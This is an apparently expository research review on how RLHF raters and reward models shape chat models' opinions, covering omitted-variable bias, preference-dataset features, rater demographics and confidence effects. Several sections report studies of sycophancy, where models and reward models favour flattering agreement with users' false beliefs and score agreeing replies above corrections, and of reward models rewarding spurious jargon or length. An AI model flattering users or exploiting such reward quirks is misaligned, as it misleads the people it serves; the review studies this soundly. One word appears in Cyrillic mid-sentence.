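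Testing for a bias towards agreeing with the user requires a different comparison, because an answer that agrees with one user can disagree with another. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters might prefer an agreeing answer because it feels supportive or because they share the user's belief. One can separate these reasons by asking the same question on behalf of users with opposite views. Raters who like agreement itself will favour whichever stance each user holds, while raters who are applying their own values will favour the same stance for both.

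### Features nobody measured

Even among equally warm answers, the two stances can differ in other surface features, such as length. Suppose the raters in the example care only about length. Among the starting model's warm answers, 80% of those that take stance A are long, compared with 60% of those that take stance B. A one-point reward for long answers then raises stance A's share of the warm answers from 58.3% to 62.1%, almost exactly the effect of the value reward. A researcher who recorded warmth but not length would conclude that the raters favoured immigration.

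Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In the original example, a regression of the style reward on stance alone gives stance A a weight of 0.2, although its true weight is zero. In general the regression finds

$$a + b\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

which mixes the value of the stance with the value of the omitted style. The error can also run the other way and make style look more important than it is. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable that makes answers both better and longer. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 in that simulation, although length has no effect, and a causal adjustment brings the weight back to about zero.

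Reward models, like researchers, can attribute raters' choices to the wrong quality when two qualities are correlated. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), simulated raters gave three-quarters of the weight to how well an answer followed instructions and one-quarter to its truthfulness. The reward models were given only the choices. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training pairs, the reward model correctly predicted 69.3% of choices on new pairs of the same kind and 64.5% on pairs where the two qualities favored different answers. At a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy was still 67.6% on pairs of the same kind but fell to 57.8% on the conflicting pairs. The usual check, which measures accuracy only on pairs of the same kind, would barely have revealed the problem. The real correlation in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind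 the experiment, is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers deliberately vary the features of the answers instead of relying on whatever pairs they happen to collect.

The weights $a$ and $b$ describe the reward model and may not match the raters' priorities. If raters care only about immigration and favour pro-immigration answers, and those answers are usually warm, the reward model could learn to reward warmth. That reward could then shift the chat model's opinions, but the shift would disappear if the raters held other views, so rater values caused it under the counterfactual definition. The within-style test shows what the reward model favours, but inferring the raters' motives from it requires assuming that the reward model learned them correctly.

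### When stance and style work together

The additive reward gives the same credit for warmth whichever side the answer takes, but real raters may not. A rater who favours immigration might find a warm tone sincere in an answer they agree with and patronising in one they don't.

Suppose raters give one point only to answers that are both warm and in favour of immigration. Stance A rises from 50% to 68.8%. The shift would disappear if raters had no view on immigration, because warmth alone gets no reward, and it would also disappear if they had no preference for warmth. A rerun that removes either cause would therefore make that cause appear responsible for the whole 18.8 points. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie with the same structure, in which a drug activates a protein and both are needed to attack the disease, so neither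 has any effect alone.

In some systems, it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle pulled by gravity and electricity, where separate laws determine the two forces. When causes work only in combination, their effect can't be divided this way. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that any reasonable division gives each cause the effect it has alone plus some share of the joint effect, and that the data don't determine the shares. Weitze proposes reporting the full range of possible contributions. For the combined reward, values could account for anywhere from zero to 18.8 points, and so could style.

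The ambiguity is much smaller under an additive reward. If raters reward both warmth and stance A by the amounts in the worked example, stance A rises by 8.4 points, while the shifts from rewarding each separately add up to 8.5. The totals differ slightly because probabilities can't exceed 1, even when the rewards add.

Interaction also complicates the within-style test. Under the combined reward, stance A rises from 58.3% to 79.2% of the warm answers and stays at 37.5% of the cool ones. A researcher who tested only cool answers would find no sign of rater values. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug does nothing if aspirin is held at zero, its usual level without treatment, but works if the patient is given aspirin. So a within-style test should report each style separately, and give an average only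 if the results are similar.

### What counts as style, and whose reward it is

Much of the technical literature treats style as noise. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* separates the features that should determine a reward from "spurious" ones such as length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines an unbiased reward model as one that would give an answer the same score if only a spurious feature changed. Length is fairly clearly spurious. Warmth is harder to classify, because an answer can be kind to its reader while arguing for a closed border, but kindness towards immigrants is already close to a position on immigration. A researcher who классes it as style and holds it fixed will remove part of the effect of rater values along with the effect of style. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, and suggest making the rewriting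 instructions specific and reading the results. Whether a taste for warmth might itself be a value is a separate question, discussed later.

A reward model may also favor a stance for reasons that don't come from the raters. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model ranked variations of "Love" highest and the Llama model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest. The raters' choices were identical, so they can't explain the difference. If a reward model still favors a stance among equally warm answers, the base model may be part of the reason. Training reward models from several base models on the same rater choices would help show how much the base model contributes.

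The imaginary reruns kept the prompts fixed, but in practice raters often write the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and also prefer technical answers. Similarly, a person who wants less immigration may ask why the government won't close the border, and then judge the replies. Their views affect both which answers they see and which they prefer. If such people ask different questions from everyone else, the data contain little evidence of how they would judge the answers to other people's questions.

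The answers offered also limit which views raters can express. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets whose raters were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which sampled answers from 21 models, the paired answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, they differed more in content. If both answers in every pair take the same side on immigration, raters' views on immigration can't affect their choices. Their preference for warmth still can, and a model trained on those choices can pick up a stance that tends to accompany warmth.

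Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, as if training a model on one question doesn't affect its answers to others. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so raters' clicks on one subject can change its answers on another, though they don't always, as with Starling's ranking of countries. A reward model's scores can therefore predict shifts that never happen, so the within-style test is more reliable when run on the chat model's own answers.

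## What do raters reward when they choose between two answers?

The worked example in the previous section assumed known rewards for stance and warmth. With real raters, researchers have to estimate these rewards, either by looking for patterns in existing choices or by rewriting answers and asking people to choose again. Most of the patterns they have found concern whether an answer addresses the question and how it presents its content. Few concern which side the answer takes, but existing datasets may contain too few pairs that differ in stance to reveal a preference for one side.

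### How to find out what a dataset rewards

A researcher can test whether raters like politeness by labeling answers for politeness and seeing which ones win, but this approach tests only the features that someone thought of. Movva and colleagues used a three-step method to discover features without choosing them in advance.

The first step finds how paired answers differ, without using the raters' choices. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and Movva and colleagues subtract one embedding from the other. People can't interpret the individual numbers in the result, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from a much simpler description. The network has 32 features and uses about four per pair, which favors features that capture common contrasts, such as lists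 against prose.

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the two answers differ in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the phrase better. If these marks don't correlate with the feature's values, Movva and colleagues discard the feature. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32 features.

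The third step estimates how each feature affects the choice:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more strongly answer A shows feature $j$ than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The weight $\beta_j$ is the effect of feature $j$ when the difference in length is held fixed. Without the length term $\gamma\ell$, the weight for a feature such as "gives detailed explanations" would include the raters' preference for long answers.

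Movva and colleagues also express each effect as a change in win rate. This is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it shows the feature more than its rival does, minus its predicted chance when the rival shows it more. An effect of +20 points could mean that the answer wins 60% of the time instead of 40%.

These effects are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. The regression tests one feature at a time and controls only for length, so omitted variables could easily bias the estimates. But there is some independent evidence that the features matter to raters. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices in writing, and 60.4% of a sample of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly picked inactive features.

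The features explain raters' choices much better in some datasets than in others. A reward model trained on the same choices predicts them better than guessing does. The features alone achieve 93% of that improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they don't describe most of what HH-RLHF's raters predictably rewarded.

### What a dataset can and can't reveal

Movva and colleagues call the contrasts from the first two steps measurable preferences, because raters' choices could reveal a preference about them. In their example, a dataset can't measure a preference between secular and traditional values if the two answers in every pair are either both secular or both traditional. Expressed preferences are the features that actually predict raters' choices.

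PRISM's creators encouraged raters to discuss contentious subjects, and several of the dataset's features concern abortion, religion or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Movva and colleagues list every feature they could describe, and the ones on these subjects record whether an answer gives substantive information or stays neutral, but not which side it takes. The paired answers may have taken different sides too rarely for a set of 32 features to capture it. Whatever the reason, the analysis can't show whether PRISM's raters favoured answers that shared their views on abortion.

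A developer can list measurable preferences before paying anyone to rate answers, which makes this kind of gap cheap to find and fix.

### Tastes that change with the dataset

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The raters differed a great deal. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset of choices by crowdworkers, and Community Alignment has raters in five countries. These are some of the effects, with length held fixed:

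| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
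| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |

The PRISM results are the most relevant to opinions. Its raters seem to have wanted a model that discusses a controversial topic without taking a position. Training on such choices could move a model's opinion distribution from support and opposition towards neutrality, even if no rater favoured one side. Tam found a similar shift in Llama's chat version.

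But the estimates aren't fully consistent. Movva and colleagues also report an effect of −8 for avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone, and an effect of zero for failing to present both sides' arguments. The short feature descriptions probably miss some of what distinguishes these answers. The penalty for definitive opinions also doesn't show whether raters objected to definiteness or to the particular opinions, since the feature doesn't record which opinion the answer gave.

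To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark 10,000 pairs from each for the same set of features. Raters in every dataset favoured direct, concrete answers, but many other preferences reversed:

- Flippant jokes helped an answer on LMArena and on Reddit, where users vote on one another's comments. They hurt it in HH-RLHF.
- LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while a dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM.
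- A critical stance that emphasises harms won votes on Reddit and lost them in Community Alignment.

Attitudes to refusals also differed. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred answers that turned down unethical requests. On LMArena, the refusals with the highest feature values were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and voters still overwhelmingly chose the other answer. (Movva and colleagues later reversed some of these choices and trained a safer reward model on the result.)

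Raters can disagree about format even when the average preference is strong. In Community Alignment, raters strongly disfavored prose on average, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs to lists. This preference also varied with age, gender and education. Surface biases therefore depend on whom the developer hires, just as political views do, and replacing the raters to change one may also change the other.

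### Why raters rejected answers about sustainability

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues doubted that the raters cared little about the environment and that a model trained on their choices would inherit this value, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. They therefore read the pairs of answers the raters had compared.

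In one comparison, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. Raters chose an answer recommending a classic black tuxedo with a crisp white shirt over one that recommended putting sustainability first by renting an outfit or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner wants help building a website, and the rejected answer advises thinking about the environmental impact of being online before starting. Movva and colleagues conclude that the raters rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with what the users wanted.

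Other results from the same dataset support this explanation. Its answers were meant to reflect diverse values, and many seem to have imposed a theme on a practical question. Movva and colleagues report that answers did 20 points better if they didn't emphasise community ties, 19 points better if they didn't emphasise technology, and 14 points better if they avoided an economic framing. A person who wants to know what to wear might well find all three themes annoying, but it's hard to think of a political outlook that opposes them all.

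The raters' politics are weaker evidence, because the 75% figure combines the centre with the left, and a person on the left can still be indifferent to sustainability. The explanation also fits some pairs better than others. When one user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, the rejected answer cited environmental concerns and lower emissions from commuting, which is at least an attempt to answer the question.

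Raters' views may also have played some part, because the penalty for sustainability varied between raters. Movva and colleagues estimate an average effect of −0.28 on the scale of the regression weights, with a standard deviation between raters of 0.22. If the effects are normally distributed, about 10% of raters preferred the answers that emphasised sustainability. The effect varied significantly with raters' politics and country.

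This variation doesn't prove that raters' values affected their choices either. The effect of leaving out food and cooking also varied with raters' politics, and that is unlikely to reflect a political position on cooking. Raters with different politics may have started conversations in which food or sustainability was more or less relevant. The data are consistent with most raters heavily penalizing irrelevance and their views having a smaller effect.

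So an average preference for or against a topic is weak evidence of raters' values. The sustainability feature records whether an answer mentions the environment, but not its position on environmental policy. To learn what raters think about a carbon tax, a researcher would need prompts about carbon taxes, each with two equally relevant answers on opposite sides. Comparing how raters with different views choose between the same answers would then show how much those views affect their choices.

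A reward model may not make this distinction. Movva and colleagues warn that it could learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability, even on prompts where sustainability is important. A chat model trained with it might then become less favourable to environmental policies. If the raters objected only to irrelevance, replacing them with people who hold the opposite views on the environment wouldn't prevent this shift.

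### Do raters reward agreement?

A model that agrees with its users can seem to share their opinions. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters encourage this agreement. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices from all the features at once, so that each feature's estimated effect accounted for the others.

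The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

A good answer will usually agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set, the model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of human experts about 93% of the time.

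They applied this to about 42,000 examples from three datasets. The table shows how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
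| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, where raters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims little or not at all. It fits LMArena less well, since its voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims even more than agreement with valid facts. These gaps aren't adjusted for length or tone, so they may partly reflect other features that accompany agreement.

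Contested moral claims are the closest of these categories to a question like immigration, and on those claims, agreeing with the user won more often than it lost in all three datasets. But this could reflect either a surface bias or the raters' values. LMArena's voters write their own prompts, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. HH-RLHF has a similar problem, because its crowdworkers were asked to judge answers as if they had written the requests themselves.

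Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment that does separate the user from the rater. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two kinds of reply to a user who stated one. The first corrected the user and explained the mistake. The second agreed with the user. To make the second as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair.

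The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to favour agreement. Some probably found the false reply convincing. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the agreeing reply higher for 95% of all misconceptions.

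Raters who believe a false claim would push a model towards giving everyone the same answer, as raters' values do. A preference for answers that agree with the user would shift the model's average opinion only if its users lean to one side or the model learns to predict their views.

### Confidence and accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how an answer's confidence affects raters' judgements of its accuracy. They asked five models for product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, and added an instruction that raters couldn't see. One version told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the subject, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive.

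Crowdworkers then marked each answer for errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
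| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Crowdworkers found more errors in the cautious answers than in the assertive ones, although the cautious answers had fewer by the researchers' count, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 50 or 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that.

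Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall quality scores from a separate group of raters (correlation 0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, because the models were also built on different base models.

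None of these tasks involved political or moral opinions. If raters reward confidence in answers about immigration as they do in how-to guides, training could produce the kind of decisiveness that text-davinci-003 showed. But PRISM's raters penalised definitive opinions, which suggests that raters may want a confident tone on factual questions and a balanced one on controversial questions.

### Biases that reward models exaggerate

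*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares the preferences of people and reward models on the same answers, looking at five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it back, following the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. In an example of jargon, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the exaggerated one says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the same pairs.

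Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The results differed considerably by feature:

- Lists: the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so here the reward models had learned a real human taste.
- Length: the models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, and often against the human majority. People don't dislike length as such. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem.
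- Jargon and vagueness: the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, because they chose the exaggerated versions far more often than people did.

On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and winning. For a reward model the correlation was +0.36. The data used to train the reward models offer a possible explanation. When only one of two answers used jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, and for list formatting the figure was 65.5%. (Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these choices as human, though the training data combine several datasets.)

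In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon instead. Rewriting an answer to add jargon doesn't add expertise, so people have no reason to prefer the new version, but the reward model still scores it higher. Any opinion shift that came with the jargon would then reflect a preference the raters don't have.

The study covered only single questions in English, and its rewritten answers were often blatant. Their blatancy may matter most for flattery, which these raters chose only about half the time. An answer that calls the user's question insightful and "absolutely right" may put people off, while subtler agreement in ordinary answers still makes raters more likely to choose them. The reward models favoured flattery no more than people did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the three general-purpose models, chose the flattering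 answer 75–85% of the time. Developers who use such models as judges could therefore train a chat model to flatter even if human raters would not reward it.

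## Do models trained on different groups of raters learn different opinions?

Models trained on different groups of raters behave differently, but there is little evidence yet that training on ratings from different real groups gives them different political opinions. The main experiment with real social groups scored the models for toxicity and emotional awareness. Another experiment measured political opinions, but it used simulated raters.

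### The case for rater values

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, describe typical rater pools as convenience samples, which overrepresent some groups and underrepresent others. If people with different politics judge the same answers differently, a politically unbalanced pool will produce slanted choices, and a model trained on those choices will learn the slant.

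Training can also exaggerate differences between groups of raters. Suppose that 65% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would choose the pro-immigration answer from a pair that differs only in stance. That answer would get 63% of choices in a pool of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and 47% in a pool with the opposite mix. A reward model that learns these proportions exactly will score the pro-immigration answer 0.53 points higher than the other answer if trained on the mostly Democratic pool, and 0.12 points lower if trained on the mostly Republican one.

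A model that starts out taking each side half the time ends up matching its raters when the weight of the reward, $\lambda$, is 1. It supports immigration in 63% of its answers if trained on one pool and 47% if trained on the other. When $\lambda$ is 5, the figures are 93% and 35%, so a 16-point difference between the pools becomes a 58-point difference between the models.

Rater values are therefore a plausible source of chat models' opinions, even if raters' politics affect their choices only modestly. But the calculation assumes that raters see pairs of responses that differ in stance, and that the reward model learns the stance rather than something correlated with it.

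### Who the raters were

Most of the published information about raters concerns research datasets. The 40 contractors behind InstructGPT are the best-known exception, and that work dates from 2022. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduce Community Alignment and compare it with two older datasets:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
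|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Raters in demographically balanced subsets | None | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Choices linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Just 28 people made most of the choices in HH-RLHF, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the data, whatever group that person belongs to. The public data doesn't identify who made which choice, so outside researchers can't check whether the raters' politics mattered.

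PRISM identifies its raters, but only one person rated the answers to each prompt. A conservative and a liberal were therefore choosing between different answers to different questions, so a difference in their choices may not reflect their politics. Community Alignment is the only one of the three that lets researchers compare several people's choices on the same prompt.

### Models trained on different social groups

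In the 2026 conference paper *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone rate answers from the same pool, which held 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. On average, about three people rated each answer.

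The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They compared liberal with conservative raters and White with Black raters on emotional awareness, and women with men on toxicity. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and, for emotional awareness, judged yes or no whether each answer recognised and considered the user's emotions.

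In their summary, Ali and colleagues report advantages of 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points for the models trained on liberal, White and female raters, respectively. The advantage of the model trained on women's ratings is lower toxicity. The table gives the pooled estimates from their results, which differ slightly from these figures, and the effects of some technical choices.

| Comparison | Score | Difference |
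|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point instead of two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | Toxicity | −0.203 |
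| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | −0.139 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Emotional awareness | +0.055 |

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt.

The technical choices mostly had larger effects than the choice of raters. But they affect how strongly the model learns what the raters wanted, while changing the raters affects what they wanted. A large effect of DPO is therefore no evidence against rater values. (Using only unanimous ratings also leaves less data, which may explain part of its poor result.)

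The group differences are more informative when compared with the total effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings, so most of what the models learned about toxicity was common to both sexes. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the gap between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.049, more than half that increase.

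### Why these are not yet opinion shifts

None of these scores measures a political opinion. A model can become more considerate of a user's feelings without changing its position on any issue, and by the definitions used here, a preference for considerate answers is closer to a surface bias than to a view on an issue. Models trained on different groups' toxicity ratings also did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and those trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity.

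Conservatives gave the answers higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. The same was true of Black raters compared with White raters. According to the extended version of the study (2025), conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating on this measure. If half of liberals' ratings reached a certain level, about 56% of conservatives' would.

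DPO learns from which of two answers got the higher rating, so a group's generosity alone can't affect it. If a group rates every answer one step higher, the order stays the same. The models must have learned from differences in which answers each group preferred, or in how consistently its members preferred them.

The scoring could also have favoured one group. If GPT-4o-mini scores answers for emotional awareness more as liberals would than as conservatives would, a model trained on liberals' ratings will score higher even if the other model learned to match conservatives' judgements equally well. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but this doesn't show that conservative raters would have agreed.

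Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in how they rated the answers for gender stereotyping, even though Ali and colleagues had generated some of the answers by telling a model to reply as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Men found the answers less stereotyped than women did. Perhaps people who disagree about gender roles can still recognise a stereotype. The raters judged the answers' qualities and did not say whether they agreed with them.

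Those instructions also linked an answer's stance to its tone. Other answers came from a model told to be empathetic or to promote equality. If the empathetic answers also took more egalitarian positions, rewarding emotional awareness could have shifted the trained models' opinions about gender as a side effect. Testing those models on questions about gender roles would have shown whether this happened, but the study scored them only on toxicity and emotional awareness.

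### How well a group predicts its members' choices

Raters within each of these groups often disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

Zhang and colleagues found similar variety on questions closer to values. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, the answers included one from each end of one of two scales of values and one balanced between them. The first scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from economic and physical security to self-expression.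 In their hypothetical example of a user struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might mention the support of the user's faith, and a secular one might say that healing takes time.

People in every country chose a wide range of answers, but the countries differed little from one another. Replacing Italian raters with Brazilian ones might therefore change a model less than replacing some Italians with others.

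Movva and colleagues found that raters' tastes in Community Alignment, such as a preference for prose and a dislike of talk about sustainability, varied somewhat between groups but also a great deal between individuals. A comparable estimate from PRISM is hard to interpret because no two raters judged the same prompt.

Demographic groups may be poor stand-ins for values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes a way to sort raters into clusters, each with a written description of its members' values. Two such clusters predicted raters' judgements better than their country did on a dataset of safety ratings, and four clusters did better than political ideology on OpinionQA. The comparison favours the clusters somewhat, because the method assigns each new rater to a cluster using some of that rater's own judgements. The clusters could therefore reflect rating habits,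 such as harshness, as well as values.

Group differences also change from task to task. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three language models with those of human raters on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity datasets. Across the gender, race and education groups, the estimated probabilities of agreement stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The amount of disagreement among human raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the raters' demographics did. The study tested models as judges, so it is only indirect evidence about people, but it is a reason not to assume that a group difference found on one task will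 hold on another.

So a weak effect of demographics doesn't rule out a strong effect of values. Choosing raters by their views on immigration would probably change a model's opinions on immigration more than choosing them by country, age or sex.

### When every answer takes the same side

Even raters with strong and uniform values have little influence on a model's opinions if the answers they compare don't differ in those values. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing PRISM's raters with versions of a GPT-4o judge, each of which always chose the answer that better fit one value, such as the more traditional or the more secular answer. They then trained two Llama chat models on the judge's choices.

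Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely worked. When the same judge compared models before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned versions won about as often as chance would predict. The researchers then kept PRISM's prompts but had one model write four answers meant to represent diverse values. With these answers, the fine-tuned models won around 70–90% of the time.

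The difference comes from how often traditional answers appeared. On the survey's everyday prompts, a set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average. Asking the model for diverse values raised this to 60%. As the covariance formula implies, a reward can't make a stance much more common if the model almost never expresses it.

This is some of the strongest evidence against assuming that a model's values match its raters'. If PRISM's raters had all been religious traditionalists who chose answers by those values alone, the result would probably have been much the same. But the experiment covers only two broad dimensions of values, and PRISM's answers may have differed more on specific issues such as immigration.

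### Whose opinions reward models favour

If raters pass on their opinions, reward models should show some trace of them. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for this trace in seven open reward models, using 493 OpinionQA questions and the PRISM data. For each survey question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer, then turned the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A model that started with every answer equally likely would have this opinion distribution after training at $\lambda = 1$.

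The reward models' opinions came closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 and people who identified with neither major party also ranked high. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. This ranking was largely similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity.

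These groups look more like the ones that base models seemed to represent in OpinionQA than the liberal, well-educated and well-paid people whom OpenAI's tuned models resembled. Nearly even probabilities may again be the cause. If a reward model's scores for two answers differ by only 0.2 points, Elle's method gives them probabilities of 55% and 45%, even if the reward model consistently scores the same answer higher. Rankings of groups can therefore mislead readers about which side a reward model would push a chat model towards.

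The agreement between reward models is also hard to explain by their raters. Starling's reward model was trained on GPT-4's judgements, while the OpenAssistant project collected its data from people. If raters' values determined which groups a reward model favoured, models with such different sources should have disagreed more. A shared measurement flaw or a tendency inherited from pretraining would explain the agreement better.

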